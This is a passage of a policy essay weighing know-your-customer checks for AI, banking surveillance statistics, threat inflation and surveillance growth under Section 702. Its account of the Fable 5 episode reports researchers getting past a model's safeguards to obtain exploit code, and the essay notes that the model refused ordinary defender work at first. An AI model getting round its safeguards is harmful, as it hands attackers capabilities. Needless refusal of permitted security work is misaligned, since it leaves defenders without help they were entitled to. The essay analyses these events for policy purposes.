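In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued against broad know-your-customer obligations for AI. It broke the case for them into eight premises and tried to show that these premises fail in practice. Its example is a law that requires an AI company to question business customers about their cybersecurity work and keep their logs for at least 30 days.

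Cato starts from the premise that Americans are generally free to do business and decide what records to keep. Supporters of checks can accept this, since a proportionality test also requires whoever wants to intrude to justify it. But the premise makes Cato's argument more relevant to legal mandates than to voluntary programmes, because a company's freedom includes choosing its customers.

The next premise is that some class of transactions carries unusual risk. Cato doubts that regulators could separate risky security work from routine work, and expects entrepreneurs to leave the field if the rules cover both. Anthropic's tiers separate code review from attack code, which shows that a company can draw a workable line. But such a line also blocks legitimate work, as the refusals that defenders complained about show. A company that faced penalties for missing a dangerous customer would probably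 block or report even more.

A mandate also makes sense only if milder remedies are inadequate. Cato suggests heavier penalties, better-funded investigators and stronger cybersecurity, and objects that nobody has tested these rigorously. The objection is persuasive for ordinary hacking, but no trial could show in time whether these remedies prevent a first catastrophic attack. A better alternative may be to give customers only a finished patch or a security alert, an approach Anthropic already uses. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that misuse is much less likely when customers receive only these outputs and can't instruct the model directly. Defenders who need only the patch would have less reason to go through a detailed check.

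Supporters also assume that knowing more about customers leads to timely enforcement. Cato's main evidence against this is the banks' reporting record, examined more closely below.

To test the premise that a company can detect risky activity precisely, Cato imagines a security tester for rural hospitals and a ransomware gang member who type the same prompt, asking the model to map a network's exposed services. Nothing in the prompt distinguishes them. That alone is a reason to find out who they are, so Cato's objection must be that the criminal will lie. How well lying works depends on the evidence required. Writing a convincing job description for Defense Access takes little effort. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognized certificates, and a recent client reference or similar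 proof. A foreign intelligence service could arrange all this, but a lone attacker would find it much harder.

Cato's strongest argument is against the premise that companies will collect only necessary information and won't misuse it. A customer's description of its security work may reveal weaknesses that its clients haven't fixed, and a thief who stole thousands of them would have a list of targets. Banks must keep the records covered by their reporting law for five years, and Cato expects regulators to want something similar for AI logs. A legislature could require early deletion or let customers hold their own logs, but it would have to write those limits into the law from the start.

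The last two premises are that detection leads to enforcement and that enforcement serves the public. Cato replies that American subpoenas have little force abroad, and that understaffed agencies may pursue start-ups because harder cases take too long. It also warns that broad rules could turn AI companies into agents of the state. These are good objections to requiring companies to report customers, but they have less force against withholding a capability, because a foreign hacker who fails the check doesn't get the tool even if nobody can arrest him.

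Cato accepts identity checks when a company gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems. Without the check, the company would often give no outsider access, so in this case the check lets more people use the system. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners in April 2026 and announced about 150 more organizations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic could examine each organization, and nobody else had to show a document. The benefit also came quickly. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified weaknesses between April and July. That count comes from Anthropic's own survey of some of the partners and doesn't show how many weaknesses they had fixed.

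A programme resembles this exception less as it grows. Specialized Access, which allows 25 users per organization, is still close to it. Defense Access has no default limit on users and gives a decision within about two days. This makes it closer to the broad checks that Cato opposes, although no law requires it.

### What the banks' reports are used for

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 and activity that looks suspicious. Cato writes that in one year, this reporting cost $59 billion and generated 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. Cato took these figures from *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, by its own analyst, Anthony (2026). Only the number of reports is an official count.

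Anthony estimated the 275. He had no total for IRS investigations in 2025, so he averaged earlier years and assumed 2,631. IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) states that 11.7% of investigations originated from a report under the act, and that 89.3% of those started with a suspicious activity report. The figure of 275 appears only if both percentages are applied:

2,631 × 0.117 ≈ 308

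2,631 × 0.117 × 0.893 ≈ 275

So the figure of 275 seems to leave out about 33 investigations that started with other reports, mostly of cash transactions. Ten days later, Anthony (2026) gave the figure without qualification in written testimony to the House of Representatives.

The $59 billion comes from a study by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a company that sells compliance services. King & Spalding's *Potential Paths To Modernizing The Bank Secrecy Act* describes a similar LexisNexis total, $61 billion, as the cost of all financial-crime compliance in the United States and Canada, so the $59 billion probably includes work that other laws require, such as checking customers against sanctions lists. In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office examined the direct costs of complying with the act at 11 banks. On average, verifying customers' identities accounted for 29% of those costs, and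 reporting suspicious and other activity for 28%. Results from 11 selected banks can't be generalized to the whole industry, but they suggest that identity checks are a large expense, apart from reporting.

It would be misleading to divide $59 billion by 275 and conclude that each investigation cost an indefensible $215 million or so, because the $59 billion is the cost to an entire industry and the 275 cases are those that one agency opened. The FBI and many other agencies search the same reports. Anthony himself cites 5,957 FBI arrests that the Treasury tied to reports under the act, though the Treasury didn't state how many of those cases began with a report.

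Most of the reports are also routine. FinCEN (2025), the Treasury bureau that collects them, counted 20.5 million cash reports and 4.7 million reports of suspicious activity in 2024. It cites as successes 37 prosecutions that agencies nominated for its awards. These prosecutions drew on 8,582 reports and produced 178 convictions. Anthony reports that in a later FinCEN survey, more than 85% of respondents said the reports helped in ways such as identifying new leads. FinCEN cautioned that low response rates might limit the value of its surveys. Investigators also have little reason to criticize a free source of information.

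IRS (2026) states that the agency's investigators searched the data in 94% of cases, and that 88.6% of the investigations they opened in 2025 had at least one report on the main subject. This shows that investigators use the reports regularly, but the 94% figure counts a routine search even if it turns up nothing new. According to Anthony, a former FinCEN director once asked the FBI what it used the reports for and learned that they were a good source of verified names and addresses.

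Anthony concludes that the police should get the information with a warrant, because most reports help only after investigators already suspect someone. This is a strong argument against automatic reporting but a weaker one against identity checks, because a warrant is useful only if the bank knows who its customer is and has kept the records. GAO has taken a more moderate view of the cash reports. According to the title of its December 2024 study, cited by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), changes could reduce the burden on banks while still giving the police useful information.

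The banking record is mainly evidence against a law requiring AI companies to report every customer above some threshold. Financial crime is common, so investigators have thousands of cases in which an old report may help. Plots to cause mass casualties are rare, so reports on AI users would have far fewer chances to help. The record provides little evidence about withholding a dangerous capability from unverified users, because that measure's value doesn't depend on how many investigations it starts.

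### Exclusion and lost anonymity

Any identity check will exclude some harmless people. Anthropic accepts only physical, government-issued photo documents, not digital driving licences, temporary paper IDs, student cards or employee badges. A refugee with temporary papers may be unable to verify an account. Independent researchers can't apply for either company's more permissive tiers, however skilled they are. A newcomer may struggle to build the public record that helps with an application, because the standard models block much of the work needed to build it.

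Applicants who are refused may not learn why. In OpenAI's user forum, the post *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* describes a security user who already had access and moved to a new account. The user passed the identity check but still saw a message that their identity "couldn't be verified" or their "account is ineligible". One complaint doesn't show how common such errors are, but either problem is hard to fix when the message doesn't distinguish between them.

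Identity checks also stop people from asking anonymously. An employee who suspects her company of dumping toxic waste may want to understand the chemicals before she tells anyone. Her email address or payment card may already identify her, but a passport makes the link much more certain. Anthropic promises not to share identity data except when the law requires it, and a journalist's source or a dissident would fear that exception. A security firm that applies under its registered name loses much less anonymity, which is another reason to limit checks to dangerous capabilities.

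The stored documents are a target for thieves, and someone whose selfie is stolen can't change their face the way they could change a password. Persona, a contractor that both Anthropic and OpenAI use, holds the ID images and selfies of Claude users. Anthropic can view them, for example during an appeal, but doesn't keep its own copies. This keeps the images separate from users' conversations, but a break-in at Persona could affect customers of several companies. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* points out that Anthropic's help page doesn't specify how long Persona keeps the data.

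### The dispute over Persona

In February 2026, researchers accused Persona of running a surveillance system for OpenAI and the government. Blaze Media's *Gamers REVOLT over age-verify scheme subjecting users to 'suspicious entity detection'* (2026) reports that the researchers found 53 megabytes of unprotected source maps, files that help reconstruct a website's original code. They described 269 possible checks, including comparisons of a user's selfie with the faces of politicians and a test for "suspicious" people. They also claimed that suspicious activity would be reported to federal authorities.

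OpenAI says publicly that it uses Persona to help verify users' ages, and Persona has announced that it is authorized to serve federal agencies. If the researchers read the code correctly, it shows what Persona's software can do. Neither the code nor the companies' statements show that OpenAI had turned on every check or that anyone sent ChatGPT users' selfies to the government. Persona also sells identity checks to other customers, and while banks have legal reasons to screen for politicians, a chatbot company may not.

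Persona's founder, Rick Song, denied the central allegation in an email that he published. He wrote that OpenAI did not use Persona's facial data for watchlists, or Persona's products for identifying politically connected people. He added that Persona keeps data for at most three years and that OpenAI's limit is one year. Song is an interested party, and the published code can't confirm his statements. An independent auditor would need to see which checks OpenAI had enabled and where Persona had sent the results.

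## How threats get overstated and how to test a claim

Many warnings about AI, like the accusations against Persona, infer what people do with software from what it can do. Critics call this threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. An exaggerated danger distorts any proportionality test, but critics can also allege threat inflation without good grounds.

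### Threat inflation and securitization

The political scientists Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. It is hard to know what a disinterested analyst would conclude, but Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives four signs of inflation, any one of which is enough. Officials may make claims that disinterested experts would not find plausible, assume the worst on many largely unrelated questions, apply double standards to intelligence by favouring whatever supports the worst case, or argue in a circle. Kaufmann finds all four in the US government's case for invading Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration argued in a circle, for example, when it treated Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons of mass destruction,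 and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

Kaufmann writes that the information needed to debunk nearly all of these claims was available before the war. He gives five reasons why public debate didn't correct them. The administration changed the question from whether the United States could contain a regional power to whether a madman might attack Americans. It controlled the intelligence agencies and published the analyses that suited it. People trusted the White House more than its critics. The press, independent experts and the opposition failed to act as a check. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had also made the public less sceptical. Scholars still disagree about the causes, and *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) argues that neither presidential power nor public fear explains the failure.

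Mueller, who later helped develop the break-even method, made a similar case about terrorism in *Overblown* (2006). He pointed out that international terrorism had killed about as many Americans since the late 1960s as lightning had, and he blamed politicians, journalists and a "terrorism industry" of consultants and contractors for exaggerating the threat. The comparison helps correct an exaggerated fear of dying in an ordinary attack. But lightning never kills a million people at once, so the comparison is less useful for judging the risk of catastrophic misuse.

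Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde examined how an issue comes to be treated as a matter of security in *Security* (1998). In their theory, a speaker presents something as a threat to survival and demands emergency measures that break the normal rules of politics. If the audience accepts this, the speaker has "securitized" the issue. They generally preferred ordinary politics, but their theory applies whether or not the danger is real, so a government can securitize a real plague or an imaginary one. Calling AI misuse "securitized" therefore describes how people argue about it and doesn't show that they are wrong to be afraid.

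### How a danger grows in the telling

Exaggeration often begins with private information. AI developers hold the conversation logs and most of the test results, and intelligence agencies hold secret reports. Both can exaggerate a threat without lying by publishing only the alarming parts. Kaufmann reports that an unnamed official said of the Iraqi weapons claims that "it was just a matter of emphasis". Outsiders can't check what the government or company left out.

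Readers can then mistake a worst case for a forecast. Suppose an analyst gives a group a 20% chance each of obtaining a dangerous virus, growing it, spreading it and avoiding the police. If these chances are independent, the group has a 1 in 625 chance (0.2⁴) of doing all four. A scenario in which the group succeeds at every step is useful for planning, but a minister who reads only the scenario may think experts expect it to happen. Similarly, when AI developers say they "cannot rule out" that a model would help novices, people can restate this as "could help" and then as "will help".

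People also lump together separate dangers, such as voice scams and engineered epidemics, which makes the rare one seem as well documented as the common one. In the Iraq debate, the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" covered both old chemical shells and nuclear bombs, although nuclear bombs can do far more harm.

Finally, officials usually suffer more for missing an attack than for raising a false alarm. Suppose missing an attack would damage an official's reputation 99 times as much as a false alarm. The official does best by warning whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 1%, and at that threshold 99 of every 100 warnings would be false alarms. Developers can face the opposite incentive. If delaying a product over a false alarm would hurt a company three times as much as a missed attack, because most of the attack's harm falls on other people, the company does best by staying quiet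 until the probability exceeds 75%. These figures are invented, but they show how incentives could push honest people with the same evidence towards opposite errors.

Every side of the AI debate has something to gain from how the risks are described. A developer that calls its model dangerous also advertises how capable the model is, and strict rules may keep out smaller rivals. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, has accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain such rules. When the threat looks serious, security agencies gain powers and budgets, and researchers who study catastrophic risks gain grants. Investors and developers who oppose regulation gain by playing the risks down, since they avoid delays and the cost of compliance. A company can switch sides depending on whether it is asking for rules or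 defending a product.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write a page or more of coherent text. It withheld the full model and published a version about 8% of the size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that such models could be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam or phishing. These harms are well short of catastrophic misuse, but the case is useful because enough time has passed to check the warning.

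The public evidence, a set of writing samples and benchmark scores, showed that the model could produce plausible text, but not that anyone would use it for fraud or that it would be cheaper than hiring people to write. OpenAI admitted much of this uncertainty, calling the decision an experiment and writing that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. The Guardian was blunter, writing in its headline that the system "may be too dangerous to release". The announcement also brought OpenAI attention, and it ended by inviting people excited about such models to apply for jobs.

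OpenAI published larger versions in May and August. In August it planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that findings from its research partners or malicious use of the latest version could change the plan. This made the warning testable. In November OpenAI released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

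OpenAI's decision to hold the model back may not explain why there was little misuse. Two graduate students had published their own version in August, after training it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so anyone who wanted a model of that size could have used theirs for more than two months before OpenAI's release. The lack of known misuse in those months is some evidence that the model was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, although two months is a short time and a spammer might not have heard of the replica.

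The general prediction held up better than the timing. Criminals now use AI to write phishing messages and impersonate people, but with models far more capable than GPT-2. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 by 2024. Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later joined Anthropic, recalled in *Import AI 375* (2024) making "very confident claims" about safety and policy. In a passage that Willison quotes, Clark says that forecasts based on a good understanding of the technology tend to come true eventually, but that he and others have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. He considers this a serious problem when such forecasts are used to justify present policy.

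The GPT-2 case doesn't fit Kaufmann's description of threat inflation very well. OpenAI stated its doubts, listed specific harms and changed course as evidence came in. Its mistake was closer to an honest overestimate of how quickly a new ability would lead to harm, which newspapers then dramatized.

### The removal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government moved much faster in June 2026 and published much less of its reasoning. Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Two days later, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted the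 administration.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Nolan writes that the government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

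Officials claimed that the jailbreak exposed hacking abilities that threatened national security. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. A second claim was vaguer. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the government suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group this was or what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter in their talks about the jailbreak.

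The government published no evidence for either claim. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and the government had described the jailbreak to the company only verbally. Amazon did not publish its report, but Anthropic gave a copy to Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity specialist, who said the researchers had mostly asked for the kind of help that defenders need every day. According to her account in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the researchers asked three Claude models to review software with known weaknesses. Fable at first refused, and the researchers needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that could test whether a patch worked.

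Dozens of security experts signed an open letter saying that other models could do the same work. They noted that the order did not cover OpenAI's comparable tools. If they were right, the government was applying a double standard, one of Kaufmann's four signs of an overstated threat. But people who use such models at work have their own reason to want them back, and Moussouris had received the report from a party to the dispute.

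At the end of the month, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models had found the same weaknesses. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. All eight other models that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. The company still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but caused more false positives during ordinary programming. It said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department itself, had examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

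The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a public post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but he did not say whether the original fear had been correct (quoted in CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that officials had first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's leading models. Security experts doubted that any developer could give one. While the controls were in force, a legal technology company sued the government, saying that they threatened its existence because its developers were in Canada.

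On the public evidence, officials overstated what the jailbreak revealed, but the underlying model could still do harm. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than any other model and nearly all human experts, and its agents had broken into real systems during tests. The dispute was about whether Fable's safeguards still kept those abilities from the public. The government can also argue that its pressure produced a better classifier. The claim about Chinese access remains untested, though there may be secret evidence for it.

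The motives are just as hard to settle. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision, since the two were already fighting over military uses of the company's models. Sacks denied any connection and said the government had acted reluctantly after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, stood to lose money from the shutdown. Anthropic, which had called Mythos dangerous in April, now had a strong incentive to call Fable's risks ordinary. None of this shows whether the jailbreak was dangerous, but running the same prompts through weaker models largely answered that question.

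### When the charge of inflation is wrong

A motive to exaggerate makes a warning less informative, but not false. Suppose an agency that wants a larger budget would warn of a threat 90% of the time if the threat were real and 80% of the time if it were not. Someone who thought the threat had a 10% chance of being real should still raise their estimate after the warning, but only to about 11%, because the agency would probably have given the warning either way. To learn more, they need to look at the evidence itself. A warning is more informative when it comes from someone who loses by giving it, such as a company that delays its own product.

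A false alarm is also hard to distinguish from a harm that someone prevented. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that might misread dates after 1999. Very little went wrong, which could mean that the repairs worked or that the danger was small. Italy and some other countries prepared much less and also had few serious failures. That suggests some of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries also benefited from corrected software that suppliers sold worldwide. The replica of GPT-2 allows the same kind of comparison. Without such a comparison, a quiet period after a warning is not evidence for either side, so we can't infer from the weeks when Fable was unavailable what attackers would have done with it.

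Experts can also underestimate how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on extinction, mentioned earlier, also asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems did so in July 2025. The AI experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the strong forecasters 2.3%. The institute wrote in 2026 that the median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating AI progress.

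The institute found a similar error in biology. In a 2025 study, it asked 46 specialists when an AI model would match a leading team of virologists on a test about laboratory problems. The typical answer was after 2030. Further testing indicated that an OpenAI model released in April 2025 had already matched such a team. A government that relied on these specialists would have thought it had at least five more years to prepare.

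These underestimates concern capability, whereas the GPT-2 warning was mainly a mistake about how soon capability would lead to harm. A person can make both mistakes at once by expecting models to improve slowly but each improvement to cause immediate damage. The underestimates are a reason to test new models often and to distrust reassurance based on last year's results. They don't show that the annual risk of an attack is high, because a model that passes a virology test still has to help someone do the physical work.

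### Five tests for a threat claim

The first step in testing a claim is independent replication, because exaggeration often starts with private information. People with no stake in the result should be able to repeat the test, or at least examine the prompts, outputs and scoring. If the details are too dangerous to publish, a developer can give them to a few outside specialists. These should include some whom the other side trusts, but Anthropic included none when it chose who would see Amazon's report.

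A claim also needs to state what the same person could do without the model. In June the relevant comparison was with weaker models, and officials could probably have made it before issuing the order. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use and how easily others can find them. The proposal is sensible, but the first criterion has a weakness. If developers compare each model only with others already on the market, every new release may add little while the total danger keeps rising. Comparing each model with what people could do before any such models existed as well would reveal this.

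The third test is whether the person making the claim can explain how a model's capability would lead to harm. For a biological attack, this means saying which steps the model helps with, which it doesn't, and what the attacker would still need to obtain. A critic can then dispute one step instead of the whole scenario. The explanation also shows which measures might help. If the attacker would still need to buy DNA, for example, screening DNA orders would be a more direct safeguard than reading everyone's conversations.

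Fourth, the claim must include a forecast that could be proved wrong, such as a predicted result in a laboratory trial with novices. "This model could enable an attack" is too vague to test. The forecast also needs a date and a consequence if it turns out to be wrong. For instance, a government might let a restriction lapse if the predicted result doesn't appear in two large trials.

Finally, everyone who makes or assesses the claim should disclose any interest they have in it, including funding, investments, competing products and, for agencies, the powers they are seeking. Disclosure helps readers decide how closely to check the evidence. It can't replace the other four tests, because people with no such interest can also be wrong.

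The table applies the tests to the two cases, using what was public when each restriction began.

| Test | GPT-2, February 2019 | Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replication | Not for the full model | No published test to repeat |
| Counterfactual | Partial: OpenAI said others could build the same model | None published |
| Path to harm | Types of misuse, but not the steps | None published |
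| Forecast that could fail | Not yet, though OpenAI promised a review in six months | None published |
| Who benefits | No separate disclosure | No disclosure by the government |

Neither case does well on the five tests, although OpenAI restricted only its own product and explained why. The government imposed its decision on a company and its users, so it had a stronger duty to show its evidence. If an emergency leaves no time for all five, a government can act on weaker evidence for a few days, provided it runs the quick comparisons at once and publishes what it can.

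The same tests should apply to reassuring claims. Someone who says that chatbots give attackers no more help than a textbook does should explain which models the evidence covers, what attackers could do without those models, and what result would prove the claim wrong.

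## How security measures grow after they are adopted

Even strong evidence of a threat justifies a measure only in the form the legislature votes on. Officials may later use the measure for other purposes, apply it to more people or keep it for longer than anyone argued for. A measure that is proportionate at first may not stay so, and critics therefore conclude that the first assessment should consider its likely later uses.

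Suppose a scan of chatbot conversations for weapons work prevents $10 billion of expected harm a year and costs users $5 billion. Parliament then lets the police search the same data for ordinary crimes. They solve crimes worth $5 billion a year, but people become more guarded and the total cost rises to $30 billion. The scan gains $5 billion a year in its original form and loses $15 billion once extended. If p is the chance that the extension follows soon after adoption, the expected gain in billions of dollars is

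5 × (1 − p) − 15 × p

This falls to zero when p is 25%. These figures are invented, but a legislature that considers only the bill in front of it in effect assumes that p is zero.

### Four causes of growth

The economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In a crisis, a government takes on new powers. It gives some of them back afterwards, but it stays larger than it would have been without the crisis, partly because people have got used to the change.

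American surveillance after 11 September 2001 fits this pattern well. Goitein (2026) told the Senate in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* that Congress passed the 341-page Patriot Act one day after its introduction. President George W. Bush also secretly authorized agencies to collect messages between suspected foreign terrorists and Americans without the court orders that a 1978 law required. After journalists exposed the programme in 2005, the government asked Congress to loosen the law, and Congress did so in 2007 and 2008. Goitein works for the Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, but the sequence of events is well documented. The 1978 law is a counterexample, since Congress passed it after learning that agencies had spied on civil rights activists and opponents of the Vietnam War.

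Function creep, the use of a power or a dataset for purposes other than the one that justified it, can happen without a crisis. One example is the EU directive on phone and internet records, which judges struck down in 2014. European governments called for it after the Madrid train bombings of 2004, but the text let countries use the records against "serious crime" and define that term themselves. A 2011 European Commission evaluation found that eight countries had allowed uses beyond serious crime, and that authorities were making about two million requests a year. Terrorism can explain very few of those. Some of the other uses were valuable, as when Irish police used phone records to help convict Graham Dwyer of a 2012 murder. But the danger of another attack like the Madrid bombings couldn't justify searches over minor offences, which needed their own argument.

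A measure can also grow when nobody changes it. The $10,000 threshold for American banks' cash reports dates from the early 1970s and would be about $80,000 today if it had kept pace with prices. Computing gets cheaper much faster than money loses value. At the rental price assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $175 million. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the same run would cost about $11 million after ten years, and a rule written for a handful of companies might cover hundreds. The rule would then catch more harmless developers. It would also miss more of its intended targets, because better training methods let more dangerous models stay below a fixed threshold.

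Fear of being blamed for a missed attack can lead officials to exaggerate threats. It also makes them reluctant to give up powers, since hardly anyone blames them for excessive surveillance. When a major surveillance law lapsed in June 2026, Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, conceded that the lapse was not "a horrific risk" but called it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could reduce to zero, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). By that standard, a government could never end a programme that had even a tiny chance of stopping an attack.

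### Section 702 and searches for Americans

The law that lapsed was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. It let American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. When one of these foreigners writes to an American, the American's messages enter the database too. The FBI can search its part of the database without a warrant, using that American's name, phone number or email address. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that a 2019 appeals court opinion and a 2024 trial court ruling lent support to requiring a warrant for such searches, while the special court that oversees FISA has rejected the idea.

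The number of foreign targets rose from 89,138 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025, almost a fourfold increase. The 2024 renewal added drug trafficking to the permitted subjects, which already included terrorism, weapons proliferation and foreign governments. It also widened the range of companies that the government could order to help. The NSA had been checking foreign travellers for links to terrorism, and in 2024 it got permission to check them for links to the drug trade.

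The table combines figures from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB).

| Year | Foreign targets | FBI search terms for Americans | Search terms for Americans at the NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center |
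|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 268,590 | 57,094 | about 3,800 |
| 2024 | 291,824 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 349,823 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

So collection kept growing while the FBI's searches for Americans fell steeply. Congress had created Section 702 for spying on foreigners, but before that drop the FBI routinely used it to look up Americans. In the first half of 2021 it ran 3.2 million such searches, largely because its software searched the Section 702 data unless an agent opted out. A surveillance court opinion of April 2022 counted more than 278,000 improper searches, according to Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. They included searches for people arrested at racial justice protests, suspects in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

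In the summer of 2021 the FBI changed the software so that agents had to opt in. In the second half of that year it ran 223,041 searches, 93% fewer than before the change. (The figures in the table count distinct search terms instead of every search, so they aren't directly comparable.) The 2024 renewal requires a written justification and advance approval for every search for an American, and the Justice Department audits each one afterwards. In the first year, 98.66% of these searches complied with the rules.

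That rate leaves out an unknown number of searches. FBI agents could narrow their results with a filter that in effect ran a new search, and until 2025 nobody counted, approved or audited these filtered searches. The Brennan Center therefore argues that neither the fall in 2024 nor the improved compliance can be taken at face value. PCLOB's staff reply that the filter almost always returned a subset of what the agent had already found, so the added risk to privacy was probably small. This seems right for most searches, but an agent who filters lawful results for one American's messages has still singled that person out.

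The same staff worry that agents now search too little. Justice Department officials told them that paperwork, constant audits and fear of discipline may be discouraging agents from lawful searches. If so, officials who face real consequences for excess will restrain themselves, perhaps too much. But FBI searches for politicians, journalists, religious figures and their organizations rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, so the restraint isn't uniform.

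In April 2026 the House of Representatives voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 for three years without requiring a warrant. Congress passed short extensions while the two chambers argued. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said the parties had been "on the cusp" of another extension before Pulte was chosen (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, *FISA*, 2026). Nearly all Democrats and 19 Republicans voted against the extension, defeating it by 218 to 198 (AP, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026). The law expired on 12 June.

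The surveillance continued after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire, and that companies must still obey them. The surveillance court had approved the programme for another year in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the agencies would generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Since collection barely changed, the months since June provide almost no evidence of how dangerous it would be to stop.

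### Powers that governments have given up

Security powers can also shrink after they are adopted. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and the NSA later shut down the narrower programme that replaced it. The Act followed Edward Snowden's leak, an unfavourable report from the oversight board, and an appeals court ruling in May 2015 that the bulk programme was illegal. The legal authority for that programme was also due to expire on 1 June 2015, so its defenders needed to win a vote to keep it and were unable to.

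One form of surveillance under Section 702 has also been cut back. The NSA used to collect messages that mentioned a foreign target, even if the target had neither sent nor received them. It suspended this practice in 2017. Congress prohibited it in 2018 but let the government restart it after giving notice, then removed that option in 2024. Each step made the practice harder to resume, which is the reverse of Higgs's ratchet.

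Monitoring of AI has shrunk too. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that required reports on large training runs. In May 2025 his administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports, days before most companies had to comply. Both measures were easy to withdraw because the executive branch had made them alone, and a new president could undo them without Congress. Large companies such as Nvidia had also lobbied hard against the chip rule, and no police force had come to rely on either measure in its investigations.

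These AI cases are weak evidence that a government would give up a mature system for searching conversations. They show that a new government can end a measure quickly, but also that a later government can restore it just as fast. The chip rule of November 2026 already restricts remote access in ways the Diffusion Rule did not. Lau and colleagues report that when the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models in June, it told the company that it "reserves the right to reevaluate".

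The phone records case is more encouraging, because an agency lost a programme it had used for years. But the public learned of the programme only through a leak, and opponents then needed two years, a court ruling and an expiry date to end it. Chatbot users would find it harder than chip makers to get a measure withdrawn. Each user would gain only a little from ending a scan of everyone's conversations, so few would lobby against it, while the agencies using the results would have a strong reason to keep it.

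### When predicted growth is evidence

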